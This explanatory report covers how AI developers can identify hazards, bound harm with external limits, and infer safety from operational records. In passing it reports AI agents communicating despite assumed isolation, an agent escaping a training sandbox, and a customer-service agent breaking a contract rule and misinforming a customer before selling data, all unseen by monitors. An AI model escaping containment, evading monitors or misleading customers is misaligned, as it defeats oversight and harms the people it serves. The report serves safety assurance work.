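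Mylius found that STPA can identify causes of harm that unstructured analysis may miss. He also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. The defects they identified "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if they had done the analysis at the start, presumably because the defects would then have been fixed. This is the best practical evidence for any of these methods, since it concerns real failures at a large technology company. But it is a judgement made in hindsight about an ordinary software service, and there was no second team for comparison.

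In 2025, York researchers including Ibrahim Habli proposed a broader structure for AI safety cases, the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument. It treats the model as one part of a whole system in a particular setting, and considers social effects as well as technical failures. It also allows for new hazardous behaviour that emerges from a frontier model's capabilities. A developer using it would have to say where the model is running and who could be affected, which the DeepMind reviewers had struggled to find out. Because the BIG argument only organises a safety case, it can make analysts look for hazards in more places, but they still need a method for finding them.

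Developers may be slow to adopt anything this demanding. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company thinks it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings emergent complexity.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to list the risks their model could pose on a large scale, including risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then analyse the list and decide which risks to assess further, but they must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code also requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour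 and emergent properties. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Code recognises affordances and context, as well as capabilities, as sources of risk.

This is broader on paper than the developers' own frameworks, but the four compulsory risks could easily become the whole list, since a company has to do extra work for every risk it adds. Those four risks already closely match DeepMind's four domains.

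The Code requires signatories to describe their risk identification to the EU's AI Office, which can therefore compare searches by competing companies, something no single developer can do. The office could then tell each company about risks it might have missed, as the British defence ministry did with its winning contractor, as long as it protected commercial secrets. It would probably learn more from companies' initial long lists than from their final short lists, because the short lists will all include the same four risks.

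## Can safeguards work against hazards that nobody has identified?

Developers will probably miss some hazards however widely they search. A hazard-agnostic mitigation is a safeguard that limits harm whichever hazard occurs, including one that nobody identified. An example is an insulin pump's hard limit on how much insulin it can deliver per hour.

A safety case that relies on this kind of safeguard argues roughly as follows:

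1. The system can affect the outside world only through certain channels.
2. A barrier limits how much harm can pass through each channel, or people can stop the system before the harm exceeds a stated amount.
3. The barrier keeps working when the system behind it fails in an unexpected way.
4. So the harm stays below the stated amount, whatever goes wrong inside.

The developer needs a complete list of channels and of the ways the barrier can fail, rather than a complete list of hazards inside the system. This is often easier to produce. An infusion pump, for example, can malfunction in many ways, but the drug reaches the patient through one tube.

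Using such safeguards still requires an understanding of harm. A limit on flow would not protect a patient from a poisonous chemical in the tube's plastic, because it restricts only the amount of fluid that gets through. A maximum dose does not protect a patient who receives too little insulin. Stopping a system protects people only if they are safe when it does nothing.

### A shell around the reactor

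A nuclear containment is a gas-tight enclosure around a reactor. Engineers typically make it strong enough to contain the steam that would escape if the largest cooling pipe broke. It holds in radioactive material regardless of what damaged the fuel.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania while the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes how the operators, unaware that cooling water was escaping, cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. The containment stayed intact and held almost all of the radioactive material, according to an earlier NRC account. The roughly 2 million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Hydrogen also burned inside the containment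 building that afternoon, which the operators had not expected, but the pressure reached only about half of what the building could withstand.

Most of the radioactive material that escaped left through pipes that carried reactor water to a neighbouring building, so a thicker shell would not have stopped it. After the accident, plants improved how they seal off the containment in an emergency.

At Fukushima in 2011, the earthquake brought down the power lines, and the tsunami flooded the diesel generators and some of the batteries, according to Gil's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, written for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Three cores melted, and all three containment vessels were breached, according to a GreenFacts summary. The containments were the last barrier, and they needed cooling to keep their pressure and temperature down, so the flood that let the fuel melt also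 disabled the equipment that protected them.

### Structures that survive damage

After the Ronan Point collapse, British building rules required designers of taller buildings to consider what would happen if any one support disappeared. The designer removes each wall or column from the calculation, one at a time, and checks whether the load can reach the ground by another route, called an alternative load path. Current guidance for England accepts local collapse of up to 15% of a storey's floor area or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller. If removing a support would cause a larger collapse, the designer must make that support strong enough to withstand a large standard pressure.

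This check works the same way whether the cause is a gas explosion, a lorry crash or something nobody considered, but it covers the loss of only one support at a time. A building with 40 columns needs 40 checks, whereas checking every pair would take 780.

The World Trade Center's north tower shows the value and limits of alternative load paths, although its designers did not follow the British rule. On 11 September 2001, an aircraft cut through about 35 of its outer columns. Other columns took up the load, and the tower stood for 102 minutes, long enough for nearly everyone below the impact floors to escape. But the fires weakened the structure carrying the extra load, and the tower collapsed.

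In aviation, a damage-tolerant structure can survive with a crack until a mechanic finds it. Engineers assume that a crack already exists and calculate how fast it would grow, so they do not need to know whether it began with a scratch in the factory or a flaw in the metal. Suppose mechanics could first detect the crack after 20,000 flights and it would become dangerous after 32,000. If they inspect the part every 6,000 flights, they have at least two chances to find the crack. If each inspection has a 90% chance of finding it, both will miss it 1% of the time.

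US regulators made damage tolerance the normal requirement for new airliners in 1978, a year after a Boeing 707 lost part of its tail near Lusaka and all six people on board died. The tail had a second load path, but nobody had found the crack in the main path, and the second could not carry the load alone for long enough.

The 1% figure assumes that the two inspections fail independently. If another part hides the crack, both inspections will miss it. The calculation of crack growth can also be wrong, as it was for Aloha Flight 243.

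### Preparing for a state instead of a cause

In 2012, the NRC ordered American nuclear plants to prepare for the loss of all alternating-current power and of normal access to cooling water. Their plans assume this loss has happened, whatever the cause. Plants would first use installed equipment such as batteries, then portable pumps and generators, which they keep on site with hoses, cables and prepared connection points. Two national centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, hold more equipment and can deliver it within about a day.

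Planners can therefore leave some causes off their list, provided they have listed the functions that keep the fuel safe. They also have to make sure the emergency does not destroy the backup, since one flood could disable both a fixed generator and a portable one stored next to it. In its findings on Fukushima, reproduced in SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, the IAEA calls for layers of defence that are independent and diverse, so that one event cannot defeat them all.

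Fukushima provides some evidence for diversity. The tsunami wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled other generators, but an air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived and helped save Units 5 and 6. American plants have not faced an emergency like Fukushima's since they bought the portable equipment, so the evidence that it would work comes mainly from drills and inspections.

### When one cause defeats every backup

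Engineers often calculate the reliability of a backup by multiplying failure probabilities. If each of two parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million, provided the failures are independent. But if 1% of the failures have a cause that disables both parts, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in a million, 100 times the first estimate.

Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, describes three cases where the assumption of independence failed:

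- In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat such a reading as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft had descended out of the ash.
- In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems. The aircraft's designers had given each system its own pumps and reservoirs, with different power sources.
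- In 1996, a guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. The backup computer ran the same software and shut down milliseconds later. The rocket broke up.

Backups can also add weaknesses. The mechanism that detects a failure and switches to the backup often has no backup itself. An idle part may also break without anyone noticing. Downer's example is a reserve component in the Boeing 737's rudder control that American regulators criticised in 1995. A safety case that relies on a barrier therefore needs a separate hazard analysis of the barrier, and that analysis can also miss hazards. But analysing the barrier is a smaller task than analysing the whole system, especially if the barrier is simple.

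### Limits on an AI model's actions

AI developers and their customers can place similar barriers around a model that takes actions, such as sending payments or changing files.

| Safeguard | What it limits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Which systems the model can change | A permitted tool gives access to a forbidden system |
| Spending cap | Money lost before somebody intervenes | Each copy of the model has its own cap |
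| Speed limit | Number of actions before somebody intervenes | One action does most of the damage |
| Limit on users | Number of people directly exposed | Users pass the output on |
| Reversible actions | Damage that lasts | Nobody notices until it is too late to undo them |
| Withdrawal | How long the harm continues | Copies run elsewhere, or customers cannot manage without the model |

Software outside the model should enforce these limits. If a bank refuses payments above $100, the limit holds even when the model misunderstands its task or follows an attacker's instructions. Telling the model never to pay more than $100 is much weaker, because it relies on the component that may have failed.

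Developers also have to test whether the model has any other way out. Before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had assumed that its agents were isolated from one another, but the agents had found a way to communicate.

An incident response plan can follow the nuclear plants' approach and start from the state in which a model is doing harm and nobody knows why. The plan should name someone with the authority to switch the model off immediately. It should explain how to cancel the model's access keys, freeze actions that have not taken effect, and preserve the records that investigators will need. Staff should practise the plan, because an emergency switch that nobody has tested may not work.

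The plan also needs something to replace the model. Airbus could tell airlines to go back to an earlier version of the A320's software because that version lacked the weakness. But an earlier AI model may share its successor's flaw, especially if the developer trained both on similar data, and it would then be no more useful than Ariane 5's backup computer. A company that uses the same model to do its work, monitor its systems and repair its software could lose all three at once.

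Stopping a model can be expensive, so a company may hesitate. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company described the pause as coming "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a developer can stop such work, although it began only after the agent had escaped.

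### The worst loss from a refund agent

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent issue refunds. The payment service rejects any refund above $100 and stops all refunds once the day's total reaches $5,000. The agent can also open up to 100 customer records a day. It can't change its own limits, and the shop believes the agent has no other way to act.

For each channel, the worst loss is at most

r × h × T

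where r is the largest number of units the agent can use per day, h is the most harm that one unit can do, and T is the number of days until somebody notices and stops it. For refunds, a unit is one dollar, so r is 5,000 and h is $1.

Staff check the refunds at 9 a.m. every working day. The longest holiday weekend leaves four days between checks, from Friday morning to Tuesday morning. Because the cap resets at midnight, the agent could spend the full amount on each of the five calendar dates in that period. T is therefore 5, and the worst loss is $25,000.

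The shop can now argue that no fault in the agent, listed or unlisted, will cost more than $25,000 in refunds before staff stop it. The shop can test the conditions this claim depends on. Engineers can try to exceed the cap, including by running several copies of the agent at once, since twenty copies with separate caps could lose $500,000. A manager can plant bad refunds and see whether staff catch them at the next check.

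If the payment service also held each refund for five days, the staff could cancel every bad refund made since the previous check, and the loss would fall to almost nothing. A delay makes an action reversible only if the delay is longer than the time people take to notice the problem. The hold would also make honest customers wait longer for their money.

The same calculation is less useful for the customer records because h is hard to estimate. The agent could expose up to 500 records before the staff intervened, and a leaked address may cause one customer no trouble but put another in danger from a violent former partner. To limit the harm, the shop would also have to know what the records contain and what people could do with them.

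If the shop also let the agent write freely to customers, the $25,000 figure would cover even less of the risk. The agent might tell someone that a faulty heater was safe to use, and a fire could cost far more than a year of refunds. Restricting the agent to approved message templates would remove most of this added risk, but would also make the agent less useful.

### Advice, slow harm and released weights

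An AI model that only gives advice can't spend money or change a file, but its users may have permission to do both. If its advice leads an engineer to turn off an alarm, the engineer's permissions determine how much damage follows. Limiting the length of the model's output does little, because one sentence may be enough to cause harm. Limiting what its users can do helps more. For example, a hospital can require two staff members to approve a dangerous drug dose, whoever or whatever suggested it. But nobody can place such a check on every decision that a chatbot might influence.

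Slow harm can add up even when a limit works as intended. Suppose the refund agent wastes $2,000 a day on refunds that look ordinary. This stays below the daily cap, but the shop loses $730,000 in a year. The calculation above still holds with T at 365 days, but the shop had assumed T was 5. An annual budget would limit this loss.

Many slow harms are hard to measure in money. If a medical chatbot gives seriously harmful advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and holds 10 million a day, it harms up to 100 people daily. Each patient's doctor may see only an ordinary mistake. The developer could withdraw the model within minutes, but only after somebody connects the cases.

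A developer can no longer withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, and anyone who has one can run it without the developer's limits. The developer then has to rely on the model being unable to do serious harm, so a complete list of the ways it could cause such harm matters again.

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), calls the company's earlier nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". The release was harmless, but GPT-2 was a weak model, so its release provides little evidence about releasing much stronger ones.

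Once a model is released, other people can still set up safeguards to protect its possible victims. Altman wants society to prepare "pathogen-agnostic countermeasures" in case AI makes it easier to create a new disease. For instance, better air filtration in buildings would slow many airborne diseases, including ones nobody had predicted. It would do little against a foodborne disease, so planners would still need to list the ways diseases spread.

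### A cap on capability

Another approach is to limit how capable the model becomes. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

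Setting such a cap doesn't require anyone to predict what a more capable model might do wrong. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made this point when he suggested common limits earlier in November. He expected further progress to bring transformative capabilities but wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

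The argument for a cap depends on weaker models being safer. This is plausible for dangers that require great skill, such as designing a new weapon. But a weaker model can still do harm because it is unreliable, and hazards already present below the cap would remain. A developer would also face the completeness problem at any cap, because it can't show that its safeguards are adequate without some account of what they must protect against.

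Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick for the cap. But Constantin notes that they do not set the first limit, say who would check compliance, or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A safety case therefore cannot yet cite the cap as a safeguard.

At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower values mean better prediction, so a cap would forbid companies from going below a set value.

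Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but described three drawbacks of using loss as the limit. The most damaging is that loss doesn't measure what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, where they practise tasks and receive rewards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

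| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A hazard-agnostic cap needs an upper bound on capability, but Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set only a lower bound.

He also objects that companies could game the measure by training a model so that its loss looks worse but its abilities stay the same. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing Z. Since −ln 0 is infinite, one Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would easily catch this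 trick but might miss a subtler one.

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). If he is right, the cap would add to a hazard it was supposed to limit.

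Data from models with published weights suggest that progress would continue under a perplexity cap. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same applied to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. That would give people more time to prepare, but it would not set a fixed limit on what models can do.

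The slower pace might not last either. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the cap stopped them from using some of them. If somebody then lifted or broke the cap, capabilities could jump. They still favour the proposal because it would allow more time and create a standard that people could improve.

Kaplan objects mainly to the choice of measure, and he supports coordination between companies. He proposes measuring capability after all training is complete, testing whether models can evade safety monitors, and tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside auditors inside the companies. These measures would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, but they depend more on knowing the hazards in advance. A capability index covers only what its tests measure, and a test of evasion addresses a danger that is already known.

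## What does use without incident show about hazards not yet seen?

Limits on a system's actions give its developer time to watch it in use. Months of use without an accident are some evidence that no serious hazard is missing from the developer's list. This evidence has an advantage over any hazard analysis, because unlisted hazards can cause accidents just as easily as listed ones. For rare harms, though, it is weaker than most people expect.

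### The rule of three

Suppose every use of a system has the same small probability p of causing harm, and the uses are independent. The chance of getting through n uses without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean record unlikely, so statisticians look for the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n uses without harm, 3/n is a 95% upper limit on the rate of harm. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death has shown only that the death rate is probably below 3%.

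Even if a million conversations with an AI model cause no harm, the true rate of harmful conversations could still be 3 per million. At that rate, a billion conversations a day would include 3,000 harmful ones. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but a million harmless conversations cannot show that.

The limit covers every kind of harm together, so a developer should not calculate it for each hazard and add the results. If none of 20 hazards has caused harm in n uses, adding their 20 limits gives 60/n, although the limit on their combined rate is still 3/n. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism.

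Showing that a system meets a very strict safety target can take an impractical amount of testing. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as the average American driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft.

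In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that nobody could establish such figures for complex software before it entered service. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) made the same argument. Sufficient testing was impractical, and engineers could not convincingly show that the software had no faults. Combining several kinds of evidence helped, but not enough. Western aviation regulators avoid the problem by asking for good software development practice instead of a demonstrated failure rate. Britain's nuclear regulator also asks for independent checks, including statistical testing, but usually for systems with less extreme targets.

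### What counts as a use?

The sample size, n, is easy to overstate. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, studied 456 recorded runs of an AI agent that handled customer service for a telecom company, with another model simulating the customers. The agent never broke the rule against making more than one tool call per message, which suggests an upper limit of 3/456, or 0.66%, on the rate of violations per run. But the runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike. Huang therefore counted tasks instead of runs, which raises the limit to 2.6%.

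The same mistake could be much larger for a chatbot. If 10,000 people hold a million conversations, and the harm depends mostly on who the person is, n is closer to 10,000 than to a million. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic in the worst case.

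The rule also assumes that somebody notices every harmful event. If the developer's monitoring catches only a fraction d of them, the limit rises to 3/(n × d). For example, if monitoring catches one case in ten and finds none in a million conversations, the limit is 30 harmful conversations per million. If the monitoring cannot detect a type of harm, the clean record sets no limit on how often that harm occurs.

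### Will the next incident be a new kind?

Most widely used systems do have incidents, and developers can learn something about unseen hazards from the pattern of those they have seen. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Geneticists use it to estimate the chance that the next genome will contain an unseen variant, and *STADS* (2018) similarly treats software testing as a search for new species.

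The Good-Turing estimate is:

chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (all incidents seen)

If any given incident in the record had happened last, its type would have been new only if no other recorded incident shared it. The share of incidents that are the only one of their type is therefore a reasonable guess at the chance that the next incident will be of a new type. If a developer has recorded 200 incidents, and 24 types appear exactly once, the estimate is 24/200, or 12%.

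*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error of this estimate at about 0.61 divided by the number of incidents. For 200 incidents, that means a typical error of up to about 5.5 percentage points, so 12% is a rough figure. The estimate also depends on what people count as the same, as does capture-recapture, which estimates how many hazards two teams missed. If a developer files every incident under "bad advice", few types will appear only once and the estimate will be misleadingly low.

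The developer can also turn the estimate into a rate. If the 200 incidents came from 10 million conversations, incidents of unseen types occur in about 24 of every 10 million. At a billion conversations a day, that is about 2,400 such incidents daily.

But the estimate does not show how severe a new type will be. The 24 types might all be minor, such as a rude reply, and the next new type could still kill somebody. The estimate also cannot show how many types remain. Twelve per cent of incidents could come from a few hazards or from thousands of very rare ones.

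### When there are too many surprises to fix

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks there may be thousands of rare hazards. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compares two imaginary cars that each drive a billion test miles and meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles.

The first car has 100 possible surprises, each of which turns up once per 100 million miles. During testing, engineers see each one about ten times. With luck, they fix them all. The second car has 100,000 possible surprises, each of which turns up once per 100 billion miles. Engineers see and fix about 1,000 of them, only 1% of the total. The car now meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles, barely more than the 1 million miles before the fixes.

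Both test records contain about 1,000 incidents. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is close to 0% for the first car, because hardly any type appears only once in its record. The estimate is about 99% for the second car, because about 990 types appear only once. An engineer who saw only the total number of incidents could not tell which car was worth fixing one problem at a time.

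Some surprises are rarer than others, and some are ordinary things in an unusual combination. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a stop sign on a pole, with a person's hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then drive on when the way is clear. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. Even after engineers find a surprise, retraining may not fix it. Koopman cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried and failed to help the robotaxi company Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses.

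### The standard for unknown unsafe situations

The car industry has a standard for hazards like these, ISO 21448 (safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF). An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers risks from functions that are inadequate for the situation even though nothing has broken, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Koopman's team found such a problem in an early vision system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

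ISO 21448 divides driving situations into four groups, according to whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers try to shrink the known unsafe group by improving the car or restricting where it may drive. They try to shrink the unknown unsafe group by searching for situations that belong in it until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they keep searching after the car goes on sale.

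Nobody can measure the unknown unsafe group directly, but a falling Good-Turing estimate would be some evidence that it is shrinking. The incidents used in the estimate have to come from real roads, because simulations and closed tracks test only what somebody has thought of, as Koopman points out.

If the estimate stays high, fixing known situations will not make the car safe enough. The car also needs to detect unfamiliar situations so that it can slow down or request help. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to provide that help. But machine learning systems tend to be overconfident about things missing from their training, so the car may not request it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues more generally that industry standards put too much emphasis on specific, identified hazards for self-driving vehicles in an open world. ISO 21448 partly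 addresses this criticism, but engineers still have to find an unsafe situation before they can correct it.

### Starting from what the developer already knows

The rule of three ignores everything the developer knew before release. A Bayesian calculation expresses that knowledge as probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives. A full calculation would need a probability for every possible rate of harm, and nobody could justify that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the developer states only what it can defend and assumes the worst about the rest.

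Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from the probability P that a system has no fault that could cause serious harm. Suppose the system runs for a year without harm, and the developer wants to know the chance of harm in a second year with the same amount of use. If the system has no such fault, it will never cause that harm. There is a probability of 1 − P that it does have one, in which case it has some unknown chance s of getting through any given year without harm.

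The probability that the system is faulty, stays clean in the first year and causes harm in the second is (1 − P) × s × (1 − s). The probability of a clean first year is P + (1 − P)s, which is at least P. Dividing one by the other gives the chance of harm in the second year after a clean first year:

(1 − P)s(1 − s) / (P + (1 − P)s) ≤ (1 − P) / 4P

The simple limit on the right holds for any s, because s(1 − s) is never more than 1/4.

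If P is 90%, the chance of harm in the second year is at most 0.1/3.6, or about 2.8%. Before the first year, the developer could say only that it was at most 10%. If P is 50%, the simple formula gives a limit of 25%, while the exact worst case is about 17%. If P is 10%, the formula gives a useless limit above 100%, and the exact worst case is about 52%.

The worst assumption is that the system has a fault that had roughly an even chance of causing harm in the first year and happened not to. If the fault caused harm often, the first year without incident would have nearly ruled it out. If it almost never caused harm, it would probably cause none in the second year either.

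The result depends heavily on P. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest estimating it from the record of similar products from the same organisation, or from how many faults the checks usually catch. Both estimates are uncertain. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong an assessment made before use can be. A high P is believable for something simple, such as software that rejects refunds above $100, but not for a general-purpose AI model, which almost certainly has some fault that could cause serious harm.

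For complex systems, the developer can instead estimate the probability that the failure rate is below some tiny value. But the predicted risk can then never fall below that value, however long the system runs without incident.

Some statisticians object to building in any pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because a cautious limit can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose an old system has caused harm 10 times in 10,000 uses, and a safer new one has run 100 times without harm. The cautious limits are about 0.2% for the old system and 3% for the new one, so a manager who compares them will keep the more dangerous system. A conservative figure is suitable for deciding whether a system is safe enough, but not for choosing between two systems with records of different lengths.

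### From one stage of use to the next

Bishop and colleagues extend the calculation to a gradual release, in which each period without incident justifies a certain amount of further use. The table gives the starting probability P that a developer needs to be 95% confident that this further use will cause no harm.

| Further use, compared with clean use so far | P needed |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as much | 50% |
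| The same amount | 82% |
| 5 times as much | 92% |
| 100 times as much | about 95% |

In the last row, nearly all the confidence comes from P, because the clean record is too short to add much.

A growing fleet uses up this allowance quickly. Suppose P is 92%, so a clean record justifies five times as much further use. If the number of vehicles stays constant, two clean months justify another ten. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time, so it increases sixfold when the time increases by a factor of √6, or about 2.45. One clean year then justifies only about 1.45 more years.

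Use of an AI service can grow faster than that. If it doubles every three months, total use becomes six times as large in about 2.6 doublings, or under eight months. At that rate, the developer can never be confident about more than the next eight months, no matter how many years have passed without incident.

This method works only while no harmful event has occurred. A single one shows that the system had a dangerous fault, and all the confidence built on P disappears. Bishop and colleagues think losing that confidence is reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong warning, but say the method needs extending for systems so widely used that even a safe version will have occasional accidents.

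Koopman objects to the whole approach in a 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*. He argues that using a clean start to justify more testing exposes other road users to undue risk, and that releasing updates in phases has the same problem. He would rather base each expansion on a stronger safety case. His objection is most convincing for the first stage, when there is no record of use and confidence rests entirely on P. If P is wrong, people on the road are exposed to the risk before anyone detects the error. In later stages, the two approaches could be combined by making the clean record one part of the safety case.

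### Why AI models break the inference

All these calculations assume that future use will resemble past use. But AI developers update their models often, and even a small doubt about an update greatly increases the testing needed. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) consider a self-driving car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough in their example to meet the target. A new version needs no further testing if the assessor is certain it is no worse, but has to drive about 19 million miles without a death if the assessor is only 99% sure.

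A change of setting has a similar effect. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, imagine moving a car from winter to summer driving, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without incident then count for only as much as about 120 summer ones. People also keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, and some may be harder than the old ones. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to adjust a limit on the probability of failure when the mix of real uses differs from the mix in testing, but a developer can only do this for types of use it knows about.

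Attackers break the assumption in another way, because they do not choose their requests at random. Suppose a filter wrongly lets through one request in ten million. It would probably pass a test with a million ordinary requests. An attacker searches for a request that gets through, then repeats it and perhaps publishes it, and the failure rate jumps even though the filter has not changed.

A clean record can also mean that nobody checked for the right problems. In Huang's telecom study, the benchmark's own check covered only whether each run ended correctly, and 231 of the 456 runs failed it. Checking the runs against 19 company rules raised the number with a detected problem to 391. Two more checks, one for actions that the agent's information did not support and one meant to predict failure early, raised it to 407.

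One rule forbade the agent from restoring a phone line whose contract had ended. The agent broke it in 30 runs, and the benchmark scored 22 of those as successes. A monitor trained to predict failed outcomes caught 161 of the 231 failures but none of the 30 breaches. When Huang trained it on that rule instead, it caught 22 of the 30 but also raised 42 false alarms. In another run, the agent told a customer that there was plenty of data left and then sold the customer more, which broke none of the listed rules.

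Huang writes that the 49 runs with no detected problem are not evidence that the agent complied. Newer models may well break fewer rules than the early-2025 model the agent used, but the monitors would still have their blind spots. A gate that refuses to restore a line after the agent has seen that the contract has ended would have stopped all 30 breaches. The case for that gate does not depend on a clean record, although somebody has to know the rule.

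Records can also lack detail. Salako and Muhammad consider software that decides when a self-driving car should brake. If the log records only that the software failed, an assessor cannot tell a needless stop from a failure to brake for a pedestrian. Salako and Muhammad find that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

### How large should each stage be?

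In a staged rollout, a developer releases a system to increasingly large groups, or with increasingly wide permissions, and decides between stages whether to continue. The rule of three gives how large a stage must be to have a 95% chance of revealing a hazard at least once.

| Rate of the hazard | Uses needed if monitoring catches every case | Uses needed if it catches 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
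| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 million |

If the hazard exists at the stated rate, a stage of this size will cause about 3 harmful events on average with perfect monitoring, and about 30 with the weaker monitoring. Better monitoring therefore allows smaller stages, which harm fewer people. Even so, a staged rollout suits only harms that society can tolerate a few times, so nobody should use one to find out whether a model helps people cause a pandemic.

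The size of each stage limits how much larger the next can be. After n uses with perfect monitoring and no harmful events, the rate of harmful events could still be 3/n, so a stage ten times as large could bring up to about 30 of them, and a stage twice as large up to about 6. Growing from 3,000 users to 30 million takes four tenfold steps or about 13 doublings. At one week per stage, the tenfold steps would take about one month and the doublings about three.

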